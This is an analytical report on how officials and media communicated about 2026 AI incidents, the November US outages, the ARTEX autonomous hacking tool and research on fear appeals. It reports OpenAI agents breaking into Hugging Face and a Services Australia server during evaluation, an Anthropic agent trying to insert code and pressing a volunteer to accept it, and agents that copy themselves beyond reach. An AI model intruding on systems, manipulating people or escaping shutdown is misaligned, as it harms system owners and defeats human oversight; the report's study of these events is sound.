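Journalists mostly used the word "rogue". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), published on 22 July, attributed the idea to OpenAI, whose post does not contain the word. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the hack "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Scimex (2026) that the headline was "rogue AI" but the real story was "economics, geopolitics and governance".

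Some of the coverage was inaccurate in ways that an official statement could have anticipated. A photo caption published with Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* said that the British institute had caught "a rogue OpenAI agent" trying to disrupt software. Nearly all the actions, including the attempt to insert code, came from Anthropic's model, and the institute had been running the agents itself. OpenAI had been in the news for two weeks, so its name came to mind first. In Australia, the headline of SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) was defensible, but to most Australians "Medicare" means their own claims and medical history, not a page of spending figures. Albanese's assurance about personal information appeared in the summary underneath. He had opened with the infiltration and left that assurance until near the end. The headline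 would have been harder to write if he had started with "a website that publishes health statistics".

The public's reaction is harder to establish. The comments under Hugging Face's post are not a representative sample, but they range from *Terminator* jokes to a user asking how to be notified of future incidents. The Engagious focus groups described earlier suggest that many people missed the Hugging Face story, and the YouGov poll suggests that people still held companies responsible despite talk of rogue machines.

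At the end of July, President Trump told reporters "we're looking at controls", and the European Commission said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed it on the incidents, according to SBS News. One of OpenAI's agents had already entered a Services Australia server by then, but the agency didn't receive a briefing offer until six weeks later, in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

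## The US outages of November 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other people's systems, and most of the public did not notice. In November, email, air traffic control, banking and other services in the United States failed within a six-day period. Many people suspected a cyberattack or an AI, but investigators found no sign of an attack. Officials could therefore truthfully reassure the public, and how they did so is the closest real-life evidence so far of how a government handles public suspicion of AI.

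### Six days of failures

Americans were already anxious before the November outages. On 21 October CISA told organisations to immediately fix critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by nearly 70% of websites. The warning came during a month of cyberattacks that became known as "Black October" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready in October*).

The failures began three weeks later. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists most of them with the organisations' explanations, and Lichtenberg's *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (2026) adds Microsoft's.

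| Date | What failed | The organisation's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 12 November | Microsoft's email, Teams and other services, for nearly 24 hours | A bug introduced in July, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity |
| Friday 13 November | Flight departures across the US, for more than four hours | An equipment upgrade flooded an older system with data |
| Monday 16 November | Payments and online banking at JPMorgan Chase, with delays at other banks | A software bug |
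| Monday 16 November | Some United Airlines departures | A "technology issue" |
| Tuesday 17 November | Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud, for some users | An internal update |
| Tuesday 17 November | Sign-in on Marriott's website and app | A technical issue |
| Tuesday 17 November | A classified internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance |

The outage that halted flights was by far the most serious. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had trouble with radar and aircraft communications at 17 of its 22 regional control centres, and airlines cancelled about 12,000 flights. Technicians linked the failure to a newly installed router in El Dorado, Arkansas. By the following Tuesday, the FAA had stopped installing such routers and switched off those already in place, according to *Megyn Kelly rips Markwayne Mullin over tech outage remark* (Backus, 2026).

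People had a specific reason to suspect AI. The FAA had introduced an AI tool for routing aircraft only days earlier, and *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes widespread speculation that the tool had brought down the old network. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said AI was not to blame for the halt and accused the contractor, L3Harris, of incompetence.

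### What officials told the public

On the evening of 16 November, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on Fox News "with 98% certainty" that the country was not seeing a cyberattack. He reported that when he asked CISA, which is part of his department, it told him that it saw no evidence of one and that the incidents appeared to be unrelated.

Mullin then said that a contact in the technology industry, whom he would not name, had told him, "I believe that it's the SI." SI stands for superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The contact believed that programs that write and repair their own code were setting off changes that older systems could not keep up with. Mullin compared this to altering one thing in a house and finding that everything else changes too. "That kind of makes sense to me," he said.

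The vice president said the same night that there was no crisis. Lauren Bis, a White House spokeswoman, repeated this on the television channel Newsmax the next morning, and news of the NSA outage broke while she was speaking (Austin, 2026, *White House Spokeswoman Insists There's 'No Crisis'*).

On Wednesday 18 November Mullin testified to a committee of the House of Representatives, alongside Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, and Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) covers the hearing. The table compares the main statements.

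| Date | Speaker | Was it an attack? | What was the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–15 November | Duffy | Not addressed here | A contractor's incompetence, for the halt to flights |
| 16 November | Mullin, on television | 98% certain that it was not | Perhaps AI programs that rewrite code, according to one contact |
| 17 November | Bis | No evidence of one, and "no crisis" | Not given |
| 17 November | Secretary of State Marco Rubio | No evidence that the incidents were related | Different in each case |
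| 18 November | Clayton | Not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack, on present knowledge | Maintenance and technical changes |
| 18 November | Raia | No indication of malicious activity, but still checking | Not given |
| 18 November | Mullin, to Congress | 98% confident that adversaries were not responsible | Upgrades that customers had not heard about |

### Mullin's two messages

No evidence of an attack had emerged by 24 November, so Mullin was probably right on the main point. His 98% figure was less useful. He gave no basis for it and repeated it on Tuesday and Wednesday, although investigators had learned more in the meantime. A real estimate would normally change as evidence came in, so he probably just meant that he was "pretty sure".

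A listener who took it literally had reason to worry about a 2% chance that somebody had just attacked the country's air traffic control. It was also unclear whether the number applied to all the incidents together or to each one. By Monday evening there had been four large failures. If each had a 98% chance of being innocent, and the four were independent, the chance that all were innocent would be 0.98⁴, or about 92%, leaving an 8% chance of at least one attack.

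Mullin's claim also narrowed between Monday and Wednesday. On television he ruled out a cyberattack, but in Congress he ruled out only "our adversaries hacking". That wording doesn't cover an attack like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no adversary behind them. Mullin may not have meant to leave that possibility open, but his second statement did not address the suspicion that a rogue AI was responsible.

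His remarks about AI did not strictly contradict his denial of an attack, because a faulty update written by an AI tool can disable a bank without anyone attacking it. But "AI did it" could mean that an AI agent had attacked the systems, that AI had written the code that broke them, or that engineers had broken them while hurrying to fix weaknesses that AI had found. Mullin's contact was describing faulty code. Many worried people online had an attack in mind, and the word "superintelligence" fits an attacker much better than a bad update.

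Journalists quickly dropped both the distinction and the source. The headline of Edwards's *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (2026), published in Newsweek, presented one unnamed person's theory as the view of the Department of Homeland Security. Fortune's headline referred to bank accounts "under attack from rogue AI", and its article presented the sentence about SI as Mullin's own belief, although he had quoted somebody else and denied an attack in the same interview. Anyone who repeats an unverified theory on television should expect news reports to leave out the caveats.

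There was also little evidence for the theory. Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with AI agents, and neither the FAA nor Chase blamed AI. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, said he shared the contact's intuition and doubted that the companies were being fully candid, but he had no proof. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, thought AI-written code had nothing to do with the outages. She thought they were cascading failures, in which one overloaded part pushes its work onto others until they fail too.

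Mullin could have relied on a better source, CISA, which had already answered the question people were asking. He drew criticism from both parties. The Democratic congressman Ted Lieu asked for "some facts before just saying stuff", and the conservative commentator Megyn Kelly said she had "zero faith" in him, though she thought the interview was a moment of honesty. Stan's *Mullin faces internal criticism over outage claims* (2026) reports quiet criticism inside the administration too. Kelly's reaction is a reason not to read the experiments on stated doubt too generously. Officials who admit the limits of their own evidence may keep people's trust, but Mullin was passing on an unnamed person's guess.

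### "No crisis" and "unrelated"

When the White House said there was "no crisis," it was giving an opinion about how worried people should be. Nobody could check that opinion, and each new outage made it seem wrong. By Tuesday morning thousands of people had missed flights and others had been unable to move money, so they could reasonably have asked what would count as a crisis. Bis would have done better to state facts people could verify, such as that flights and payments were running again.

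Fox News gave the Monday interview a similar emphasis, judging by its video title, *Mullin urges Americans to 'breathe' amid tech disruptions* (2026). Telling people to breathe assumes that their problem is fear, but many wanted to know whether their bank would work on Tuesday.

Rubio responded better to public unease by calling the reports "unsettling". But he also said there was no reason "at all" to think that the incidents were related. The evidence supports him if he meant that no single attacker was behind them, but he went too far if he meant that they had nothing in common. The next day, Clayton told Congress that organisations were patching and upgrading their systems faster than before, and that people should expect consequences. Two outages can both result from a general rush to change old systems without having a common culprit.

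The officials never explained this difference clearly. Someone who heard Rubio call the outages "unrelated" on Tuesday and Clayton give one explanation for several of them on Wednesday could easily have concluded that the story was changing. Officials could have reconciled the two statements by saying, "Nobody coordinated these failures, but some of them may have happened for similar reasons."

### What Clayton and the FBI got right

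Clayton's testimony was the best of the statements. He tied his conclusion to "what we know today", so he could revise it without having misled anyone. He also accepted that the timing raised questions, and said, "The American people should ask us these questions" (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026, *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*). This treated suspicion as reasonable, whereas Mullin said at the same hearing that there was "no cause" for the fear online.

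Clayton still left a gap. He ruled out a coordinated or state-sponsored attack, but an attack by an AI agent that nobody had directed would be neither. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026), published the same day, added "malign actor". That term covers criminals, but it does not obviously cover an AI agent in a test that had gone wrong. If investigators had looked for traces of AI agents and found none, officials should have said so in those words.

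Of the three, only Raia described the search in his reported remarks. He said that FBI cyber teams had taken part in the investigations "from day one" and had found no malicious activity, which makes "no indication" more informative. He weakened this by adding that the FBI would keep working to be "120 percent sure". Neither that figure nor the 98% Mullin gave the committee at the same hearing was a measurement.

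### The explanation by patching

Officials settled on the explanation that rushed software repairs had caused the outages. On this account, AI models have become very good at finding weaknesses in software, so organisations hurry to repair these weaknesses before attackers can use them, and repairs to old and complicated systems sometimes break those systems. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) passes on a Washington Sun report that bank executives and NSA sources had told Congress much the same. Its headline is accurate only in the indirect sense that AI made the repairs urgent.

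Experts interviewed for ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) found this plausible. Arun Sundararajan of New York University said that ways of finding flaws had improved dramatically, but ways of fixing them had not kept up. His colleague Vasant Dhar was less satisfied, saying "no one has fully explained anything".

Dhar had a point, because the explanation fits some of the failures much better than others. Clayton linked the NSA outage to maintenance involving PHP, the software in CISA's October warning. Apple blamed an internal update, and an FBI official traced the Chase outage to software that the bank had released that day, but neither account shows that the change was a security fix. The FAA was replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable. Microsoft's bug dated from July. United never gave a public explanation beyond "technology".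 Most of these causes fit Clayton's phrase "maintenance and technical changes" but not the narrower "patches against AI hackers".

Still, officials could have used the idea much earlier. When CISA called for immediate repairs in October, it could have added that hurried repairs might cause short outages and that an outage would not by itself mean an attack. People would then have had an explanation ready when their bank's app stopped working. Mullin made a similar proposal at the hearing. He wanted companies to tell customers when an upgrade was coming, because silence led to fear online.

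The officials also told people little about what they could do. The most practical advice in Backus's article came from a cybersecurity expert outside government, who warned that criminals would exploit the banking outage by sending fake messages about customers' accounts. He advised people not to click on links in unexpected messages.

On the morning of 17 November, a spokesperson could have said: "We have found no sign of an attack on these systems, by people or by an AI agent. We are still looking at what caused each failure. Many organisations are updating old software quickly, and that sometimes breaks things, so there may be more short outages. If you get a message about your bank account, do not click on the link. Call the number on your card." This assumes that investigators had checked for AI agents. If they had not, the spokesperson should have left out "or by an AI agent" and said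 when that check would finish.

### How unusual was the week?

Many people wanted to know whether so many failures in so few days could be chance. Officials mostly answered by denying an attack. They could also have explained how often such failures happen (the base rate).

Americans sent nearly 6 million reports of problems with websites and apps to the tracking service Downdetector in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year (Walker, 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*). But Downdetector had counted only three major outages over the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

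So people were right that the week was bad, but major outages had not become more common over the month. Officials should explain both facts, because giving only the monthly figure would seem to deny what everyone had just experienced.

A rough calculation shows why a cluster is weak evidence of a plot. Suppose that major outages fall on random days, at an average of five every 30 days. In any five-day stretch the expected number is 5 × 5/30, or about 0.83. The standard formula for random events, the Poisson distribution, then gives the chance of three or more:

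1 − e^(−0.83) × (1 + 0.83 + 0.83²/2) ≈ 0.05

That is one stretch in 20, and a year contains 73 separate five-day stretches, so about four of them should contain three or more major outages by chance. Innocent clusters should be even more common than this, because real outages are more likely when many organisations change their systems at once.

People's attention also makes clusters of failures look bigger. After the halt to flights, reporters and the public were watching for the next failure, and the list grew to include a sign-in problem at a hotel chain and trouble reported by a few thousand of Apple's hundreds of millions of users. In another month, neither would have looked like part of a national emergency. "No one notices when things go right," Fong-Jones told Axios. The security expert Bruce Schneier said that people see patterns whether or not they exist. PBS News' *Why do people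 believe recent tech failures must be connected?* (2026) also blames the way social media works.

An honest official would mention the limits of the base rate. It does not rule out an attack, because an attacker could strike in an ordinary month. It also does not cover the halt to flights, because nationwide halts are too rare for a monthly average to be meaningful. The only other one since September 2001, in January 2023, happened after a contractor accidentally deleted files, which is reassuring but is only one case.

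A short public version could have said, "This was the worst week in a year for reports of online problems, so you are not imagining it. But major services fail about five times in a normal month, and they failed three times in the last 30 days. A halt to flights, however, is very rare, and we are investigating this one separately." Nobody tested whether this would have changed many minds.

### Generators and canned meat

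CBS News' *Costco sees surge in panic buying after string of tech outages* (2026) reported that shoppers were reacting to the outages. It cited David Bellinger, an analyst at the investment firm Mizuho Securities, who found that 21 of the 26 expensive generators on Costco's website had sold out by Sunday 15 November. This figure does not show how many generators Costco had in stock or how quickly it normally sells them.

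The timing is a bigger problem for the story. Costco's finance chief, Gary Millerchip, said that sales of rice, canned goods, water and batteries had risen toward the end of October, more than two weeks before Microsoft's services went down. Inland News Today's *Costco shoppers panic-buy water, generators after freak outages* (2026) repeats the explanation he gave Bloomberg, "a variety of concerns on social media". Survival Frog, a company that sells emergency food and radios, reported that its sales from 27 October to 16 November were up 450% on earlier weeks. That period includes the first outages but starts well before them.

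Two other events in late October could explain the buying. On 22 October the British government launched a campaign called "Be Ready", which urged families to store three days of water and food, and some cash. Within days there were reports that the Pentagon wanted its major bases in the 48 contiguous states to be able to run on their own for at least 90 days. A worried American could have read both as a hint to stock up, though neither was advice to American shoppers. The November outages may have prolonged or increased the buying, but they cannot have started it.

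It is also unclear how large the stockpiling was. Costco's US sales, excluding petrol and adjusted for new stores, rose 8.1% in the four weeks to 1 November, the same pace as earlier in its financial year. Mizuho estimated that growth then sped up to between 11% and 12%, though some of that may have been holiday shopping. By comparison, American toilet paper sales on 12 March 2020 were 734% higher than a year before. Mizuho has an interest in spotting sales trends that clients can trade on, and Survival Frog's chief executive has one in telling people that others are stocking up.

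A rush to withdraw cash would have mattered more. The Federal Reserve's figures showed about 3% more currency in circulation than a year earlier, but they ended on 11 November, five days before the Chase outage, so they cannot show whether customers withdrew more cash in response.

Buying a generator is a sensible precaution for a household that expects power cuts, so none of this was panic in the sense disaster researchers use. The stories about "panic buying" could have caused some of the buying by giving readers a reason to hurry.

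### What the polls measured

Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, the most direct poll on what people believed, surveyed 1,050 likely voters on 18, 19 and 22 November. It found that 46% thought the problems were part of a coordinated cyberattack on US infrastructure, 28% thought they were a coincidence, and 26% were not sure. The margin of error was three points, so the share who suspected an attack was probably short of a majority.

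The three shares in Rasmussen's summary add up to 100%, so respondents had to choose between a coordinated attack, a coincidence and "not sure". Someone who accepted Clayton's account of hurried maintenance had no exact match, because outages with a common cause are not quite a coincidence. Someone who thought an AI agent had acted alone might have picked "attack", as the closest option, or "not sure". The 46% therefore does not show how many people blamed AI or how many blamed a foreign state.

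Rasmussen's results have often been more favourable to Republicans than those of other pollsters, and the polling site 538 dropped it from its averages in 2024. It is hard to say which way a Republican lean would tilt the answers to this question, because Republicans may be more willing to believe a Republican administration's denials, but suspicion of the official story was not confined to one party. The poll also covered only likely voters, not all adults.

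In a YouGov poll for The Economist conducted between 20 and 23 November, about two in three people thought that major outages had been more frequent than usual lately (*Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often*, 2026). Outages were more frequent than usual in the week that Downdetector measured but not over the month, so whether respondents were right depends on what they took "lately" to mean. YouGov also found that 65% were very or somewhat worried about major cyberattacks on US computer systems, including 27% who were very worried. There had been a month of real attacks in October, so that worry does not show that people disbelieved the officials about November.

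Neither poll can show whether the official statements worked, because both began after Mullin's television interview and no published survey appears to have asked the same question before officials spoke. Rasmussen found that 46% of voters suspected an attack. If the figure had been 60% on 16 November, the drop would suggest that the reassurance helped. If it had been 35%, suspicion grew during a week of denials, perhaps because of the denials themselves, the NSA outage or the headlines about SI.

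A pollster could have learned more at little extra cost by showing Clayton's statement to a random half of its respondents, showing the rest nothing, and then asking everyone what caused the outages. With a third group, it could also have tested Mullin's remarks about SI. Many respondents would already have heard some of this on the news, which would have made the effect harder to detect, but any difference between the groups would have come from what they had just read.

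## How to warn without making people give up

Officials had good news about the November outages, but in a real attack they need people to act on bad news, and frightened people sometimes do nothing. Fatalism means giving up on protective action because the threat seems impossible to affect. An attack by an autonomous AI could easily cause fatalism, because few people know how such a system works and many have heard that it may be smarter than they are.

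### How a warning leads to action or denial

The communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why some frightening messages work and others fail. In her model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop paying attention. If it frightens them, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether a protective action would work and whether they could carry it out.

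People who believe both of those things try to reduce the danger. People who doubt either one are still frightened, so they try to reduce the fear instead. They may deny the danger, avoid the subject, decide that officials are exaggerating, or resign themselves to whatever happens.

Suppose officials announce that an AI agent is emptying bank accounts. If they also tell a customer that one call to the bank will freeze all transfers, and give the number, the customer will probably call. If they say only that the agent is fast and unusually capable, the customer has no way to become safer, and can feel better only by deciding that the threat is hype or that the money is already lost. On Witte's account, making the agent sound more powerful would make this customer even less likely to do anything useful.

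### Whether fear without a remedy backfires

Psychologists disagree about that last prediction. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published the largest analysis of frightening messages, covering 127 articles, 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. Most of the messages were about health. On average, they moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour toward the advice by 0.29 standard deviations, so about 61% of the people who saw one were more inclined to follow the advice than the average person in the comparison group.

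Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had an effect size of 0.43 when they told people they could protect themselves, and 0.21 when they did not. They found no circumstances in which frightening people backfired. The effects were larger for actions that people take once than for actions they have to repeat, which is a reason to ask the public to switch on two-step login rather than to "stay vigilant".

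Two years earlier, the psychologists Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reached a less favourable conclusion from much less data. They counted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour rather than stated intentions. In the six studies that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. In 2018, Kok, Peters, Ruiter and others again argued that it is a mistake to believe frightening messages work. Dolores Albarracín, who had worked on the 2015 analysis, and a colleague replied that such messages do change behaviour in experiments.

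Much of this dispute is about what it means for a message to lack efficacy. Smokers who see a poster of a diseased lung with no advice may still know that they could quit, so the poster's effect doesn't show how people react when they know of no remedy, which is closer to their situation in an attack by an AI agent. The studies that Peters and colleagues relied on are better evidence about that situation, but there are only six of them, and a finding that a threat had no effect doesn't show that it did harm. A government can act without settling the question, since both sides expect a warning to work best when it includes something people can do.

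### Fatalism in the COVID-19 pandemic

The clearest experimental evidence of fatalism in an emergency comes from an online study of 3,610 people in the United States and Britain, which the economist Jesper Akesson and colleagues ran in spring 2020. They told one group that a person with the coronavirus would infect five others, which was experts' higher estimate. They told another group the lower estimate, two, and gave a control group no estimate. Then they asked participants how willing they were to take precautions such as keeping away from others.

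Participants initially believed the virus was far more infectious than experts thought, and the expert figures partly corrected this belief. The more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to take precautions. Willingness fell by roughly half a percentage point for each additional person they expected a carrier to infect.

Akesson and colleagues explain this with a model in which people cannot avoid everyone. As an invented example, someone who would meet ten infected people could cut that to five by staying at home more.

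| Chance of infection at each meeting | Risk after ten meetings | Risk after five meetings | Gain from staying home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 41% | 24 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 97% | 3 points |

If someone wrongly believes a virus is so infectious that staying at home would hardly protect them, giving up is a reasonable response. But this reasoning leaves out the people they might infect, for whom their staying at home could matter a great deal.

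The experiment measured only what people said they would do, and the effect was small, at half a percentage point. But when Sarah Dryhurst and colleagues surveyed ten countries during the same months, in spring 2020, people who saw the virus as a greater risk reported taking more precautions, though the survey cannot show which caused which. Both findings could be true if people respond differently to different facts about a threat. Hearing that a disease is severe gives them a reason to avoid it, but hearing that it is very infectious may also convince them that avoiding it is futile.

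A warning that stresses an AI agent's speed and reach could also make people give up on defending their systems. An official who announces that an agent has probed 10,000 systems in a day should also say how many it got into, if investigators know. If it got into only 40, people are more likely to conclude that defences are worth the trouble.

### Five colours and no instructions

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a terrorism alert system with five colours, from green for low risk to red for severe. Officials moved the national level between yellow and orange but never below yellow. They used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners.

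When the alert level rose from yellow to orange, people learned that they should worry more but not what they should do differently. The presidential directive that created the system listed protective measures for federal agencies, not for households. When officials did suggest an action, many people doubted it would work. In February 2003, with the level at orange, they advised families to keep plastic sheeting and duct tape for sealing a room against a chemical or biological attack. Shops sold out, and comedians mocked the advice. Within days, Tom Ridge, the homeland security secretary, asked people not to start sealing their doors and windows.

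A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 found that the public was at best indifferent to it and at worst had lost confidence in it. In April 2011 the department replaced the colours with alerts that describe a particular threat, explain what the government is doing and recommend steps for the public. Each alert has an expiry date, so it can't stay in force just because nobody cancelled it.

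It is hard to tell how well the new design works, because the department issued no such alert in the first four years. In December 2015 the department added a milder category, the bulletin, for general trends rather than specific threats. Officials evidently still wanted a way to express general worry, as cyber security agencies now do about AI.

### What the British and American agencies wrote about AI attacks

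In November 2026 agencies in both countries were dealing with ARTEX, a free program that uses AI agents to break into computer systems. A user types a goal in ordinary language, and the agents turn it into commands. Its developer said it was for authorised security tests, but criminals and state hackers started using it.

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), a blog post by three of its staff. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes much of it. The FBI had already issued a technical alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), on 13 November. Its announcement of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), covers AI hacking tools in general. The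 table sets matching sentences side by side.

| Subject | NCSC, 24 November | FBI, with date |
|---|---|---|
| What has changed | "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" | "a broader shift toward SI-driven, largely automated cyberattacks" (5 December) |
| What attackers gain | The tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to" | People "with minimal technical expertise" can run complex operations against many targets (13 November) |
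| Speed | A forgotten key "can be found in minutes" | Some intruders gained privileged access "in under three hours" (13 November) |
| Detection | The tools are noisy and easy to detect, though future ones may not be | The tools are noisy, but their speed leaves defenders "limited time" (13 November) |
| Whether defences work | "Nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by good practice | The recommended steps "reduce the likelihood and impact" of intrusions (13 November) |

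The two agencies mostly agree on the facts. Both found that the tools are fast, cheap and noisy, but the NCSC led with how the noise helps defenders and the FBI with how the speed hurts them. They also made different but valid comparisons of skill. The NCSC compared the tools with what a typical attacker can already do, while the FBI considered beginners, who gain the most.

They differ most on whether defences work. A hospital IT manager who reads that good practice would have stopped nearly everything has a reason to spend the weekend putting it in place. The FBI also had evidence that defences can work. It reported that security software on victims' computers had blocked some of the attackers' attempts to reach the servers that control who can log in, but it put this in brackets in a table of technical codes.

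The NCSC's sentence has limits too. It covers only attacks that the agency has seen, so it leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed. It also describes only November 2026, and one of the post's three writers, David Chismon, had recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. The agency's other messages were more alarming. On 3 November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In the headline of a news release, *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026), the agency predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. A week after the reassuring post, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

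A specialist can reconcile all of this. Attackers are using old weaknesses, but faster, and better AI models will make that worse. Someone who sees only the headlines gets a series of similarly urgent warnings, much as Americans did when the terrorism threat level stayed at yellow or orange. The series began in June, when allied cyber agencies jointly warned that assumptions about risk could go out of date in "months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

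### What "super intelligence" adds to a warning

The FBI's notices use "Super Intelligence", or SI, where the British ones use AI. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Most people who work on AI instead use it for a hypothetical system that exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

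According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order instead gives SI the definition of artificial intelligence already in US law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set, such as a program that suggests films.

The FBI's own evidence fits the ordinary meaning badly. Among the attackers whose ARTEX systems analysts examined, most were using inexpensive Chinese models from the DeepSeek Flash family. The December notice also describes "internal SI tools" that read a company's emails and invoices and that criminals can trick with hidden instructions. The same word therefore covers both the attackers' software and the office tools they can trick.

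No experiment appears to have tested how the label affects readers. Witte's model suggests that it would do harm, because nobody expects a password or a software update to stop something smarter than any human. When Mullin referred to "the SI" during the November outages, listeners had to guess which meaning he intended. The label could also make one attack look like two. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", so a Californian could read a state warning about AI and a federal one about SI without realising that both concern the same hackers.

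The FBI can't drop the term, because the order covers public communications, but it could explain it in a few words: "SI, the federal government's term for all artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots". Both notices spell out the abbreviation without such an explanation, so journalists had to provide one. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, told Newsweek's readers that the FBI was using the phrase in place of artificial intelligence, on the administration's orders.

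The notices are clearer about who is responsible. They describe "cyber actors" using the tools and say ARTEX needs little human input "beyond initial objective setting", so a person still directs the attack by choosing its goal. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) mentions the hackers but adds the word "autonomous", which the FBI had itself used for ARTEX in November. Readers who have followed the Hugging Face story could easily take that word to mean that the AI picks its own targets.

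### What an ordinary reader could do

The advice in the NCSC's post is for organisations, so members of the public can do almost nothing directly with it. But they would learn from the post that their hospital or bank can keep such attackers out, which is a reason to expect it to. The NCSC could have given these readers something to do by linking to the "You & your family" section of its website, with one sentence of explanation.

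The FBI's December notice is a "Public Service Announcement", but its "Tips to Protect Yourself" begin with actions for organisations, including listing every system that faces the internet, restricting access to administrators' consoles and replacing permanent machine passwords with short-lived ones. The notice also lists 102 internet addresses linked to the attacks, for network staff to check. A reader at home could report a crime to the FBI's complaint centre, but would find little else to do. Skinner gave these readers advice from Erica Portnoy of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group: update devices, use a different password for each account and turn on two-factor authentication.

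The November alert reached readers even further from its intended audience. On 19 November JC Post, a local news site in Kansas, reprinted it in *FBI warning* (2026). The reprint describes the threat in full and encourages readers to follow the recommendations in the "Mitigations" section, but leaves that section out. It also gives only a link to the table of techniques, which contains evidence that security software had worked.

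The reprint and the FBI's copy also differ on the effects of a compromise at a backup service with more than 2,250 downstream client organisations. In the FBI's copy the compromise "enabled access" to them, while in the reprint it "resulted in attempted sign-ins". The bureau may have revised the sentence. The difference matters to anyone wondering whether defences are worth having, because an attempted sign-in may have failed.

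These texts were written mainly for network staff, so it would be unfair to judge them as failed public messages. But agencies should expect general news outlets to repeat any warning about AI attacks, so they should put a paragraph for everyone else at the top. The FBI has already addressed "the public" about scams, in *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (December 2024). A separate FBI notice on criminals who impersonate senior officials suggests agreeing on a secret word with family members, so that they can check who is calling. A family can do that in a minute, and it works however good the cloned voice is.

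The same approach would suit the ARTEX attacks. According to the November alert, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Those people can't repair a bank's server, but they can change reused passwords, watch their accounts and be wary of callers who know their details. For now the FBI is concentrating on organisations. *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) describes its 90-day campaign as help for defenders against fast-moving intrusions.

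### Which claims of helplessness are true

If an AI agent attacks with no person directing it, people will hear claims that nothing can be done. Officials should know which of those claims are wrong.

AI agents cannot get through every defence. The tools in the NCSC's post and the agents in the summer's incidents relied largely on ordinary weaknesses such as exposed passwords, and they often failed. The agent that pressed a volunteer to accept harmful code during the British institute's test failed because the volunteer refused. If an agent's model runs on a company's servers, the company can also cut the agent off as soon as it knows which account to close.

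Some claims of helplessness may be true. If an agent runs on a downloaded model and has copied itself to many machines, no single company can stop it. Even ordinary software is hard to withdraw. The developer of ARTEX took it down on 8 October, but copies and a paid version kept it in circulation, and by early November researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Individuals also have no influence over whether an agent gets into the local water company, and officials should not pretend otherwise.

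Officials should discuss claims about future AI separately from a current attack. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote recently that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems 1,000 times smarter than people in every field. He may be right, but that is an argument about what companies should build. An official who brings it into a briefing about a failed payment system will leave people thinking that the agent in the payment system is that intelligent.

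Governments have tried to reduce helplessness by inventing things for people to do. In 1980 the British government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet on preparing for nuclear war. It advised families to whitewash their windows and build an inner refuge from doors propped against a wall. Critics ridiculed it because propped doors would not protect anyone near an explosion, but sheltering indoors would have saved lives among families far enough away to face only fallout. The booklet would have been more believable if it had stated plainly where its advice could not help.

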